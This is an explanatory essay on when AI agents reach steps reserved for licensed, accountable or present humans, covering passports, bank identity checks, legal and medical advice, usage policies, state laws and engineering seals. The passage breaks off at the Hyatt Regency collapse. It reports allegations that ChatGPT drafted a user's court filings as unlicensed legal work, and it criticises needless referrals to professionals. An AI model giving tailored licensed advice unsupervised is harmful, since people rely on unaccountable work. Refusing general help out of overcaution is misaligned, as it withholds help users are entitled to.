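# When AI agents should escalate tasks to credentialed or physically present humans, and how to recognise that boundary

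## Which steps need a particular person, and why skill does not settle it

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser, email or code. Agents can now do large parts of many office tasks, but some tasks include a step that counts only if it is taken by someone who can prove their identity, holds a licence, is accountable for the result or is physically present. For example, an agent can find the form for a first US passport, fill it in from the applicant's records, work out the fee and book an appointment at a post office. It cannot complete the application, because *Execution of passport application*, a section of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires a person who has never held a passport to appear before an authorised official, swear or affirm that the application is true, and sign it.

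Many people renew a passport without appearing in person, because an adult whose last ten-year passport is recent enough can often apply by post or online. The form is about as hard to fill in either way. Under the regulation, the purpose of appearing in person is to help establish identity, and in a renewal the old passport already provides much of that evidence.

The *principal* is the person or organisation the agent acts for, which in the passport example is the applicant. A *reserved step* is valid or reliable only if done by a person with a certain identity, qualification, accountability or physical presence, as with the passport oath. The *boundary* is the point in a task where the next step is reserved. *Standing* is the legal or institutional position that makes a person's act count, as distinct from the skill to perform it. *Escalation* means stopping at a step and passing it to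 a suitable person, with whatever that person needs to do it.

Lawyers use "agent" more widely, for anyone who acts with another's authority, and they have long sorted acts by who may perform them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, cites the common-law rule that an agent may not delegate its authority without the principal's permission, except for "purely ministerial" acts, meaning routine acts that require no judgement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes AI agents delegating to humans as one form of delegation. Escalation at a boundary looks similar, but the human uses a power the agent never had, such as an official's power to administer an oath.

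The boundary can fall within what looks like a single job. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026), California's SB 903 lets an AI score a screening questionnaire but not interpret the score.

### The four requirements

Some steps depend on identity, so only one individual can do them. Under the US rule *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must be able to form "a reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. The rule leaves much of the method to the bank, which may examine documents, compare the customer's details with outside records, or do both.

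Meow, a US financial technology company, lets AI agents open business accounts on this basis. Its chief executive, Arvanaghi (2026), describes the process in *Business Banking Account for an LLC*. The agent signs up with an email address, reads the passcode from the inbox and submits the company's details. It then sends a link to the human owner, who enters a Social Security number, photographs a driving licence and takes a selfie. Arvanaghi says this takes about five minutes and calls the step human "by design, not by limitation". This is a vendor describing its own product, though a company that sells automation has little reason to exaggerate the part it leaves to people. Second-hand accounts can omit this detail. The Miami Herald's *Meow now lets AI agents open a business account and move money* lists identity checks among the things an agent can complete from one prompt, so an agent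 that planned from that article would not expect to need a human for them.

Payments raise the same difficulty. The law firm Freshfields (2026) explains that UK and EU rules generally require two independent proofs from the payer, drawn from something the person knows, something the person has and something the person is. An agent that had the customer's PIN could type it in, but the bank would then have weaker evidence than it thought that the customer had approved the payment.

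**Qualification.** Other steps require a licence, but anyone who holds it can do them. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño point out in *The Delegation Divide* (2026) that a model can halve the time a radiologist spends on a scan report but cannot sign it, because a licensed radiologist has to read the images.

**Accountability.** An engineer who seals a drawing accepts responsibility for it by name. Such steps need someone who will answer for the result, even if that person delegates the work. *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* (2026), an essay on delegating work to agents, states, "Managers delegate execution, not accountability." The accountable person is often also qualified, but a director who signs off a company's accounts must answer for them and may hold no professional licence.

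Someone has to go and look at a trench to judge whether it is safe to enter this morning, because that depends on the current state of the soil, water and supports. The person mainly contributes a reliable observation, since signing off on an unsafe trench does not make it safe.

A single step can involve several of these requirements, and different people may have to meet them. At the passport counter, the applicant supplies identity and presence. The official, who may be a postal worker or an employee of a court clerk, is covered by *Passport agents and passport acceptance agents*, in the same Code of Federal Regulations. The official must have completed training and must certify that they personally watched the applicant sign, and that the applicant appeared, showed proper identification, supplied photographs that are a true likeness and took the oath. The official's part therefore involves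 qualification, presence and accountability. The official must also avoid conflicts of interest, including the sale of passport-related services, so a company that sells an AI agent for preparing passport applications probably could not have its own staff witness them.

The mixture also varies between institutions. At Meow, the owner can pass the identity check from a phone, whereas Chase's *Get ready to open your business checking account* lists the owner of a sole proprietorship among the people who must be present when a branch opens the account. If someone holds a power of attorney for the business, Chase lists that person instead, so the right document can allow another person to take the owner's place. An agent has to look up the specific bank's procedure because it cannot infer these requirements from how bank accounts generally work.

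### Skill and standing

A step can require a particular person even when an agent could perform it just as well. The Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin gave part of the reason in lectures at Harvard in 1955 on the things people do by speaking, such as naming a ship or making a bet. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Langshaw Austin (1911—1960)* explains his view that such an act depends on an accepted procedure, which "appropriate persons" must invoke in adequate circumstances. If a bystander at the launch says the right words, however beautifully, the ship still has no name. Austin called this a misfire, meaning that the act is "null and void" rather than badly done.

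Austin distinguished misfires, which have no effect, from abuses, which take effect even though the right person goes through the procedure without the proper thoughts or intentions. An engineer who seals a drawing after a careless glance has still sealed it and must answer for it, while a flawless check by an agent leaves the drawing unsealed. Neither skill nor standing can therefore make up for a lack of the other.

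Austin's account is most plausible for institutional acts, such as oaths, seals and signed medical reports, which are the acts that matter here. Peter Strawson objected that many speech acts rest on the speaker's intentions and need no convention. For example, nobody needs standing to beg a friend not to leave. His objection is fair for language in general but does little to weaken Austin's account of institutional acts.

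A more practical objection is that licences exist largely to keep unskilled people away from dangerous work, so an AI model that outperforms licensed people might seem to have earned one. The Cicero Institute, a US policy group, has drafted a model state law along these lines. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a company offering clinical services through AI would receive a two-year provisional licence, and would graduate from it once its performance at least matched that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state failed to decide on an application within 90 days, the company would automatically receive the provisional licence on the basis of its sworn statement. Earlier versions of the bill failed in Idaho and Iowa in 2026.

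Even under this scheme, skill would not be enough, because a legislature would have to make measured performance a basis for standing, and the licence would belong to a company, which regulators and courts can act against. Others reject the analogy with clinicians. According to Nonalgorithmic, Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official of the US Food and Drug Administration, answers such proposals by noting that an agent remains "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more people's health in a day than any licensed clinician. The American Medical Association, which represents doctors and so has a stake in the matter, says in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot be. The argument may run for years, but whichever side has the better case, an agent in the middle of a task has to follow the rule in force where the step will count.

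### Missing information, low confidence and optional approvals

Agents stop to ask people things for many reasons, and most do not involve steps reserved for a particular person. If the agent preparing the passport application does not know the applicant's travel date, it can get the date from the applicant, a spouse, a travel agent or a booking confirmation in the inbox, and then carry on. But only the applicant can take the oath. An agent that is very good at spotting blanks in a form might still miss this step, because by then the form has no blanks left.

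An agent's confidence in its answer does not determine whether a step needs a particular person. An agent that is unsure how to convert a foreign address into the format a form requires may be able to look it up without involving anyone. But even when the agent is almost certain, and correct, that every entry on an application is true, the applicant must still swear to it. A rule that escalates only when confidence is low will therefore miss steps that the agent could do competently but that are reserved for a particular person.

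Other steps involve a person only by choice. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) observe in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, that people typically still review and finalise the purchases that agents line up for them. At Meow, each payment that an agent prepares waits by default for the owner's approval, but Arvanaghi explains that owners who accept the risk can switch the approval off. The agent must wait for approval as long as the owner keeps that setting. The setup Arvanaghi describes has no such switch for the identity check, and the owner cannot waive the bank's duty to know its customer.

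These differences explain why a more capable model removes some needs for human help but not others. Better search and reasoning fill gaps in information and reduce doubtful answers. If a model reads scans more accurately, a hospital may need fewer second opinions, but the report still needs the same signature. Identity, qualification and accountability requirements change when an institution rewrites its rules. The need for presence also depends on equipment. A camera or sensor may let an agent check some facts without a better model, but that does not help where a rule requires a person to witness the event. A more capable model may also make a boundary easier to overlook, because an application that looks complete gives less sign that anything remains to be done.

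### How much work is affected

Nobody has counted reserved steps directly. The nearest thing to a measurement is the Agent Delegability Index, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published in October 2026. They had two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rate all 18,796 task statements in O\*NET, the US government's database of what each occupation involves. The ratings run from 0 to 3. At level 0, an agent has no meaningful role. At level 1, a person does the task with AI help at each step. At level 2, partial delegation, an agent can complete substantial parts by itself, but a person must still perform at least one essential step, or review and correct the work before use. At level 3, full delegation, the person only assigns the task and accepts the result. The models disagreed on 32.5% of tasks, and in those cases the lower rating was used.

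An occupation's score is the share of its work that reaches at least level 2:

ADI = Σ wₜ · 1[levelₜ ≥ 2]

Here wₜ is the weight of task t, which reflects the task's importance and frequency, and the weights in an occupation add up to one. The bracketed term equals 1 if the task reaches level 2 and 0 otherwise. The researchers averaged these scores using employment figures for 146 countries and found that 35.2% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable to agents, and 2.5% is fully delegable.

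The gap between those two numbers does not give the size of the reserved class, because Level 2 includes both tasks that need a licensed signature and tasks where somebody merely ought to check for mistakes. The barriers the models flagged alongside each rating are a better guide to that size. A physical barrier means the task needs presence or manipulation. An accountability barrier means law, licence or professional liability requires a human to perform or sign it. A trust barrier means the task depends on in-person trust, care or persuasion. An access barrier means it depends on systems, data or places an agent would not normally reach.

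Accountability flags covered 44.8% of task weight for professionals, 40.0% for technicians and 35.5% for managers, compared with 10.8% for clerical workers. Clerical work also has by far the largest share of full delegation, which fits the idea that agents can finish a task when nobody has to sign for it. Physical flags covered 94.1% of task weight in elementary occupations, such as labouring and cleaning, and 90.3% in agriculture. These physical figures are too broad for deciding when to escalate, since most of the work is lifting, digging and cleaning, and only some of it is checking something in person. The accountability flag combines qualification with accountability, and identity has no separate flag. Because one task may carry several flags, the percentages cannot be added together.

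Full delegation was most likely for tasks that the models estimated would take a human about twelve minutes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño suggest that longer tasks combine several steps, including judgement and sign-off, and that one step that needs a human is enough to keep the whole task at level 2.

These results all depend on the judgement of language models, which varies with the model and the prompt. The partly delegable share is 35.3% using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% using Haiku's. When the researchers re-rated 1,500 tasks with a system prompt that described the model as a coding agent with tools, Sonnet placed 56.8% of them at level 2 or above, up from 37.6% under a neutral prompt.

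As a check, a group led by Jiménez Londoño, with student raters, scored 300 of the tasks without seeing the models' answers. They gave the same level as the models' consensus on 71.0% of the tasks, and agreement was 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect and near misses lower the score less than wide ones. That is high, but a coauthor led the rating, and nobody recorded who scored which task, so agreement among the human raters can't be measured. Of the 50 tasks that the human raters thought an agent could finish outright, the models put 42 at level 2. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to disagreement over whether a person still has to check the result.

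The researchers also told the models to rate tasks by what is technically feasible and to leave legal limits to the flags, yet their own radiology example stays at level 1 or 2 because a licensed person must sign. The models may have mixed the two in the same way. If so, some work is rated below level 3 because AI lacks the standing to do it and some because AI lacks the skill, in unknown proportions. The index also applies American task descriptions to every country, though licensing rules may differ. Because each rating covers a whole task, an accountability flag does not show which step needs the person.

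## Licensed advice: telling general information from work reserved to a professional

An agent can often tell that a task needs an oath or a seal because a form has a space for it. Licensed advice is harder to recognise because lawyers and doctors deliver much of their work in words, as a language model does. An agent can go from explaining how evictions work to telling a tenant how to fight one without any visible sign that the task has changed. Anyone may give the explanation, but in much of the United States, advising another person on their own eviction counts as practising law, which requires a licence.

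### What a licence does

To get a licence, a person must first show competence. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) explains that state bar associations typically control who may practise law by setting licensing and certification requirements. Medical boards do much the same for doctors. A licence also binds a particular person to duties, such as keeping confidences and declining to bring hopeless cases. A board can question, suspend or strike off someone who neglects these duties, and a client harmed by bad advice knows whom to sue.

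A lawsuit now before a federal court in Chicago shows why those duties matter. Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability claim in January 2024 and asked her lawyer a year later about reopening it. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) reports that he reminded her that the release she had signed ruled this out. She then turned to ChatGPT. In a complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*, the insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that the chatbot helped her file 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements, and then start a new lawsuit. No court has ruled on those allegations. Still, the lawyer had reasons to say no beyond his knowledge of the law, because courts can penalise lawyers who file baseless papers and a state can take away their licence, which ChatGPT did not have.

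Law and medicine reserve some acts for licensed professionals, partly because clients often cannot tell good work from bad until it is too late. Other people also rely on the result. A pharmacist fills a prescription without repeating the diagnosis, and Nippon and the court had to deal with Dela Torre's motions regardless of who wrote them.

Licensing rules reserve certain work for professionals, but anyone may share general knowledge about it. According to Bloomberg Government, a non-lawyer's best-selling book on estate planning led to a misdemeanour conviction in 1967, which was overturned under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A book of this kind gives every reader the same information, regardless of their estate.

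### Signs that information has become reserved work

An agent can best recognise this boundary by asking whether its answer depends on one person's facts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* exempts general information, such as what a law says or how a treatment works, as long as nobody applies it to "the individual's circumstances". A question can include a personal detail and still call only for general information. If someone mentions that they are sixty and asks what statins do, the explanation is the same as for anyone else. But whether they should start taking one depends on facts such as whether they have liver disease, so an agent that answers that question is advising a patient.

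It also matters whether anyone will act on the answer. A law student's exam question may describe a tenancy in more detail than a tenant would, but nobody will lose a home if the analysis is wrong. Anthropic also exempts internal drafting and research other than the final recommendation, so an agent can write a memo about a real tenant's case for a lawyer who will form her own view. If the same memo is going straight to the tenant, a qualified person must review it first. An agent therefore has to know who will read its output, which it often cannot tell from the request alone.

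Another sign of reserved work is that the output has a legal effect, which happens more often with agents than with chatbots. A prescription lets a pharmacist dispense a drug, and a filed motion requires other people to respond. Builders can check for this automatically because it tends to coincide with a tool call, such as a submission to a court's filing system or a pharmacy's portal, whereas the shift from information to advice can happen in the middle of a paragraph.

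The last sign is an implied professional relationship. The most obvious way an agent implies one is by claiming a title, as when it calls itself "Dr" or signs off as someone's attorney. It can also do so without a title, for example by reviewing a patient's readings every Monday and telling them whether to carry on with the same dose. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), argues that the law should stop chatbots from presenting themselves as licensed clinicians or implying that they provide equivalent care.

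These signs can build up gradually. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) notes in a discussion paper cited by Nonalgorithmic that a conversational device may begin by informing and end by directing. An agent that classifies only the opening request will miss this shift. Splitting up a task creates a similar problem. Looking up a deadline, counting the days since a tenant moved out and choosing a form may each look clerical, but together they amount to telling the tenant that she has a case. The agent therefore has to check what it is about to deliver as well as each step that went into it.

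### Two requests, from general to reserved

If a tenant asks an agent how long a landlord has to return a deposit, the agent can give the state's deadline, link to the statute and explain how small claims courts work. This is general information even though it concerns a single state, because every tenant there would get the same reply.

The tenant then uploads her lease, some photographs and a letter from her landlord deducting $900 for a stained carpet. She asks whether he can do that and what she should do next. The agent would now have to apply the statute to her case, and she is likely to act on the result. Anthropic's definition of a legal recommendation covers advice on a person's rights or on what to do in a specific legal matter. It also covers preparing a claim for her to sign or file, which is her likely next request.

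The tenant can sign that claim without a lawyer, since people may generally represent themselves. But the law restricts who else may advise her or choose her legal arguments. The agent may therefore need a lawyer for the advice as well as the tenant for the signature, because her willingness to sign the agent's draft does not make it a lawyer's work.

The answer also depends on the state. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court held that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents for a fee, was not practising law, because it helped customers complete forms with information they had entered themselves. An agent that asks a South Carolina tenant for her name, address and the amount withheld, and copies the answers into a standard form, is doing something similar. If it reads the lease and picks the grounds for her claim, the ruling protects it much less. Other states define legal practice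 differently, and Anthony Davis, a legal ethics lawyer, told Bloomberg Government that the definition is often simply what lawyers do. An agent cannot apply a circular definition, so where the local rule is no clearer than that, it should treat the choice of claim as reserved for a lawyer.

The medical request concerns blood pressure. A man asks what his tablets do and which side effects are common, and the agent can tell him. He pastes in his doctor's letter and asks what "titrate" means. The agent can explain that too, because Anthropic exempts help in understanding advice that a qualified person has already given, provided the explanation does not add a new recommendation. Then he reports two weeks of high readings and asks whether to double the dose. Adjusting a dose is on Anthropic's list of medical recommendations. (If he mentions chest pain, the agent should tell him to call an ambulance,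 and the question of licences can wait.)

If he asks the agent to get him more tablets at the same dose, his location matters again. Utah has an automated refill programme that uses AI. Nonalgorithmic cites a July 2026 Associated Press report that found doctors wary of it. A renewal in Utah may not need a new decision by a doctor, but elsewhere the agent should assume that it does. Even in Utah, permission for software to refill a prescription would not obviously cover doubling the dose.

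### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

Many agents run on models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and both companies restrict licensed advice in their terms of use. These terms bind the people and businesses that use the models, but do not by themselves change what a model will write. Bloomberg Government found that ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request after OpenAI revised the wording of its terms in October 2025, and OpenAI said it had not changed how the model behaved. Builders therefore cannot rely on the terms alone to keep a model from giving licensed advice.

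OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force from 29 October, prohibited "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. The clause did not specify who was advising whom, so read literally it might have applied to a person asking about their own rash. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, instead prohibits "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind without such involvement. This wording covers a company that sells a rash-checking agent but not a person asking about their own rash. The newer policy also forbids users to state or imply that the AI itself holds professional credentials or authorisation. Neither version defines appropriate involvement, so a builder must guess whether a doctor has to read every answer or can approve the system once.

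A change to the human-review clause matters more to agents. The 2025 policy required human review before anyone automated high-stakes *decisions* in areas such as law, medicine and housing. The 2026 policy covers high-stakes *actions*, including transactions and submissions. Filing the tenant's claim is a submission that affects her rights, though it is hardly a decision about her. The reviewer need not hold a licence, so the tenant's own check might satisfy this clause but not the rule on tailored advice.

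Anthropic is more specific about who must review what. Before a high-risk recommendation reaches someone who might rely on it, or before anyone uses it to carry out a decision, a qualified person must meaningfully review it and have the authority to change it. "Qualified" means having the training or experience to evaluate the output, plus a licence where the law requires one for the underlying activity. That person remains responsible for the result, and the individual affected must be told that AI helped to produce it. (Whether a review was meaningful is hard to establish afterwards, and a later section deals with that.)

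The list of high-risk areas extends well beyond the traditional professions to credit, insurance, housing, employment and public benefits. It also includes preparing a person's tax return for them to file. Anthropic also makes the need for human review depend partly on the outcome. Where the law permits, an agent may pay an insurance claim, or approve care that a clinician has ordered, without human review. If it would refuse the claim or pay only part of it, a qualified person must review the decision first. The agent therefore can't determine whether it needs to escalate until it has assessed the claim or request.

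Anthropic has also changed its position. Its 2025 *Usage policy update* limited the high-risk requirements to outputs shown to consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current policy covers anyone who uses the products to make a high-risk recommendation. Its definition of legal advice still refers to advising "an individual", so an agent that advises a company on its own contract appears to fall outside the requirement. But state laws on legal practice may well treat the company as a client, and Anthropic tells users to follow local law where it is stricter.

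Both companies also publish documents on how their models should behave, which bear on the opposite mistake of sending people to a professional unnecessarily. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec directs the model to give people useful information on legal, medical and financial questions and to keep any disclaimer short. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats needless caveats as a failure and favours frank advice that fits a person's situation. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's usage policy, which requires a qualified professional to review tailored medical advice. The constitution is probably meant for people talking to Claude about their own lives, while the policy is aimed mainly at those who pass Claude's recommendations on to others. Builders of agents usually pass recommendations on, so they should plan for the reviewer.

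### The law at the end of 2026

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, bars developers and deployers of AI from using terms that falsely suggest a health care licence, as Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* explains. It also bars them from implying that a licensed professional is providing the advice or assessment, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 903*, an analysis that restates the existing rules. An agent can comply with AB 489 and still give a great deal of medical advice, so long as it does not pose as a clinician. The older AB 3030 requires health providers to include a disclaimer and directions for reaching a human in any AI-generated message to a patient that contains clinical information, unless a licensed professional has read and approved it.

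Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, the California bill that would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but not interpret the score, on 30 September 2026. It had passed the Assembly by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate by 40 to 0 (LegiScan, *CA SB903*, 2026). The bill would have required a licensed professional's review and approval before AI could make therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations, produce diagnoses or treatment plans, detect emotions, or carry out triage and screening. Software authorised by the FDA to talk with patients could have done so, but could not have made therapeutic decisions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected to the breadth of these restrictions, including the requirement to directly approve routine screening results, and invited further work on preserving professional judgement.

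California's governor signed AB 1979, which bars health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices from using AI to independently perform any clinical function that the law reserves to a licence holder (CalMatters, *AB 1979*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Paubox's *California bill would bar AI from replacing licensed clinical judgment*. It binds health care organisations, so it does not directly cover an assistant that a patient runs at home. It also does not list the reserved functions, so an agent in a clinic has to find them in the separate laws that govern doctors, nurses and pharmacists.

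Illinois went further on therapy. Its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act (2025) prohibits therapy through AI unless a licensed professional delivers the service, and restricts chatbots from holding therapeutic conversations or writing therapy plans without a clinician's direct oversight. Baker Donelson reports that Nevada and Utah have also banned or strictly regulated AI therapy. Because Utah is strict about therapy but permissive about prescription refills, an agent has to look up the rule for each function rather than infer it from a state's general approach to AI.

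In law, the case to watch is the insurer Nippon's suit against OpenAI, filed on 4 March 2026 (Pierga, 2026, *GPT, Esquire*). Nippon is seeking $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* describes the central question as whether OpenAI practised law by suggesting a legal strategy and generating documents for court. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the suit, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, 2026, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer’s Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*). Nippon's claim also depends on ChatGPT not being a licensed lawyer, so the dispute is over whether drafting Dela Torre's motions counted as practising law.

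The case was still pending in October, and it may resolve less than builders hope. Illinois has a 1917 statute that bans corporations from providing legal services to customers, which Kalish calls the obvious fit. Nippon instead sued under an older act written for unlicensed individuals, so the court could rule for OpenAI because that act does not suit a company's chatbot, without deciding whether chatbots may give legal advice. Nippon is also the opponent of the person who received the help, and a user harmed by bad advice would bring a different claim. Davis doubts that such a user could easily sue for malpractice, because that generally requires some agreement to provide legal advice, and OpenAI's terms disclaim one.

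### Whether an AI service should hold a licence

Under the Cicero Institute's model act, whether a company needs a licence for its clinical AI depends on how independently the software acts and how serious the condition is. Software that only informs is exempt. Software that makes suggestions needs a licence if the condition is critical and urgent. Software that carries out clinical actions under human supervision needs one for chronic and critical conditions, and for preventive care if it orders tests, drugs or devices. Fully autonomous software always needs one.

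*The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) argues that restrictive laws have encouraged unregulated consumer tools and delayed access to care. Under its scheme, the provider would carry malpractice insurance, so an injured patient would have someone to claim from, which the institute says users of consumer apps lack. *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (Cicero Institute, 2026) adds that insurers have no way to pay for an unlicensed AI service, so companies sell to patients who can pay cash. These arguments are reasonable, but they are less persuasive because the act also weakens the accountability it promises. Nonalgorithmic notes that version 2.1 caps some damages for companies in its trial scheme and shields the named medical director from automatic professional liability for the AI's outputs. It also stops other licensing boards from restricting reliance on the services.

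The AMA says that AI cannot be licensed as a physician, but it used the word "licensure" in a framework for clinical AI in October 2026. A footnote, which Nonalgorithmic quotes, defines it as authorisation to operate "in a defined clinical capacity, not licensure to practice medicine". A regulator might, for example, authorise a system to adjust one class of drug within set limits, and that authorisation would not cover diagnosing a rash. The AMA would divide liability according to who had the authority, the information and the ability to prevent the harm. Developers would answer for what they build, health systems for where they deploy it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise.

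The two camps differ most clearly in practice on tailored advice given directly to a patient. A bill on the Cicero model before the Iowa Legislature defined "advisory AI" to include software that analyses a patient's data and gives potential diagnoses straight to the user, provided the output is meant to inform clinical judgement and not to replace it. Under the institute's scheme, advisory software for a non-critical condition needs no licence. Whyte would not let a chatbot suggest that a user has a condition such as anxiety or depression, and would send any tool that diagnoses or treats to the FDA for review as a medical device. The same answer could therefore be exempt from licensing under the institute's scheme and come from a regulated device under Whyte's. The Iowa test also depends on the maker's intent, which an agent cannot observe and a company can easily assert. A better test would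 consider what the patient is likely to do with the answer.

Joshua Sharfstein, the former FDA official whose objections to licensing agents appeared earlier, published six principles for overseeing them in JAMA Health Forum in September 2026. Much of his argument concerns how agents are used. A patient may have good reason to trust an agent that adjusts blood pressure medication when their own physician has recommended it, but the same software may carry more risk when anyone can use it outside such a relationship. He also wants independent checks on promotional claims, and wants clinicians and professional bodies to work with developers to decide which patients an agent serves and what its limits are. Which steps an agent should leave to a professional therefore depends partly on how it is deployed, and a builder who copies a clinic agent into a consumer app changes those steps even if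 the code stays the same.

### Protection and access to help

Those who want to keep this work reserved to licensed professionals argue that a licensed human notices things that software misses and is accountable for failing to notice them. In a release from the Office of Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 903, Joy Alafia of the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists warns that technology can overlook emotional cues, worsen psychotic episodes or offer validation in place of therapy. Sharfstein similarly says that talking to a counselling agent may go well in moderation and badly at more than twelve hours a day. Software could easily count those hours, but it is harder to ensure that somebody has a duty to act on them.

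Their opponents reply that a professional is often unavailable. TechNet, a technology industry group, said in August that SB 903 would put "a clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when behavioural health workers are already scarce. Many people already use AI for this kind of help. One in five teenagers and young adults turn to chatbots for something like mental health support, according to survey results cited by Whyte. Two recent studies cited by Kalish flagged AI writing in more than 18% of court filings by people without lawyers, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. These figures show demand, but not whether the users were better off.

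Both sides have something to gain. Lorena Gonzalez, who leads California's federation of labour unions, told National Nurses United (2026) that another of the bills Newsom vetoed would ensure that AI tools "do not replace our jobs". The Cicero Institute accuses the professions of protecting their income, but the damages cap it proposes would protect the income of AI companies. These interests are a reason to ask what a given restriction prevents, though they do not make either argument wrong.

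Hardly any of the rules described here stop an agent from explaining a statute or a doctor's letter, or from helping someone put their papers in order, so an agent that answers such requests with "consult a professional" withholds help and protects nobody. The case for reserving work to professionals is much stronger for acts such as filing a motion or changing a dose, where an error can be hard to undo and other people rely on the result. According to Nippon's lawsuit, Dela Torre had received a clear answer from her lawyer and went to ChatGPT because she wanted a different one. If that account is accurate, it complicates the access argument.

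Tailored advice is hardest to handle when the person has no professional to turn to. If the tenant cannot afford a lawyer, a rule that only a lawyer may advise her does not get her one, and she will probably file her claim with whatever help she can find. An agent still has to follow the rule, but it can at least refer her to a legal aid office or the court's self-help desk and give her an organised file to take there.

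## Engineering sign-off: what a seal certifies and why an agent cannot supply it

Several US states let an engineer seal a design only if she directed the work while it was under way. In those states, an agent that completes a set of drawings and then looks for an engineer to seal them has escalated too late. A lawyer, by contrast, can often form her own view of a memo after an agent has finished it.

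### How a design becomes a sealed document

Suppose a shop owner in Alabama wants a steel canopy over the entrance. The ABA Forum on Construction Law's *50-State Survey of Licensed Design Professional's Stamping and Sealing Obligations* (2018) lists what must happen before an engineer may seal the drawings. The owner must bring the request directly to a licensed engineer or to someone at the engineer's firm. The engineer must supervise the work and contribute to it before it is complete, though unlicensed staff may do much of the drafting and arithmetic. The engineer must then review the finished drawings, make any necessary changes, and document that all of these steps took place.

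An engineer who meets these conditions is in *responsible charge* of the work. The National Society of Professional Engineers' *Responsible Charge* defines the term as "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work", a definition taken from a model law written by NCEES, the national council of state licensing boards. Alabama also requires the engineer to have made the technical design decisions, so that clients can reasonably presume they are getting the services of the engineer they hired.

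The seal is a stamp, in ink or generated by computer, with the engineer's name and licence number. An engineer who adds it with a signature and date certifies that they prepared the drawings or had responsible charge of them and that they are competent in the subject, and accepts responsibility for the work. The date ties the certification to one version, because Alabama requires anyone who revises a sealed document to describe and date the revision. Unfinished drawings can go out without a seal if large bold letters mark them as preliminary and not for construction.

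Most people who rely on the seal cannot check the engineering. A city official issues a permit based on the drawings, a fabricator cuts steel to match them, and customers walk under the canopy, all without recalculating whether it can withstand a high wind.

### Sealing work that someone else prepared

In Alabama, an engineer who takes over a design that another engineer cannot finish must perform all the professional services again, including assembling a complete design file with calculations and building code research. Only non-professional work, such as drafting, can be kept as it is.

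Missouri's Supreme Court has been more flexible. A building company refused to pay its architect an extra $17,000 for revisions to the design of a warehouse and office, and the architect would not seal the plans. The company turned to an engineer, Bruce Bird, who did the structural and storm-water calculations, revised the roof structure and sealed every page. The state board suspended his licence for three years because he had not supervised the architect. The court reversed that decision. Judge Wolff (2008), in *Bruce F. Bird, P.E., Respondent, v. Missouri Board of Architects*, explained that the law on seals allocates responsibility and does not require an engineer to supervise another licensed professional.

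An agent's drawings would probably not get the same treatment. The court accepted Bird's late arrival because a licensed architect had done the earlier work. It treated supervision as the safeguard for work by unlicensed people such as drafters, and an agent is also unlicensed. Rules vary, however, and at least one state accepts a thorough review, with any necessary corrections, of work by certain people exempt from licensing.

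The NSPE ethics board's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* concerns an engineer who used AI to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to draft plans for infrastructure at the same site. The engineer checked the report's key facts against journal articles, and the board accepted that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control. It still criticised the engineer for uploading the client's private information without permission and for leaving out citations. The engineer gave the plans only a cursory review, and the client found misaligned dimensions and missing safety features required by local regulations. The board concluded that the engineer had not been in responsible charge of the plans, citing NSPE's position that it is not enough to review documents after they are prepared without having been involved in developing them.

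These two findings are slightly inconsistent, because Engineer A also reviewed the report after the AI had drafted it. But Engineer A had supplied the material, refined the draft with further prompts and tested the result. The board compares using AI to directing an intern, where the engineer sets guidelines and constraints, challenges the recommendations and makes sure they understand the output. An agent can support this involvement by bringing design choices to the engineer before they are settled. If it presents forty finished sheets instead, the engineer may not be able to tell which assumptions produced them.

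### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell into the crowded lobby of the Hyatt Regency Hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The hotel had been open for about a year. The fourth-floor walkway hung directly above the second-floor one, and steel rods connected them to the roof.

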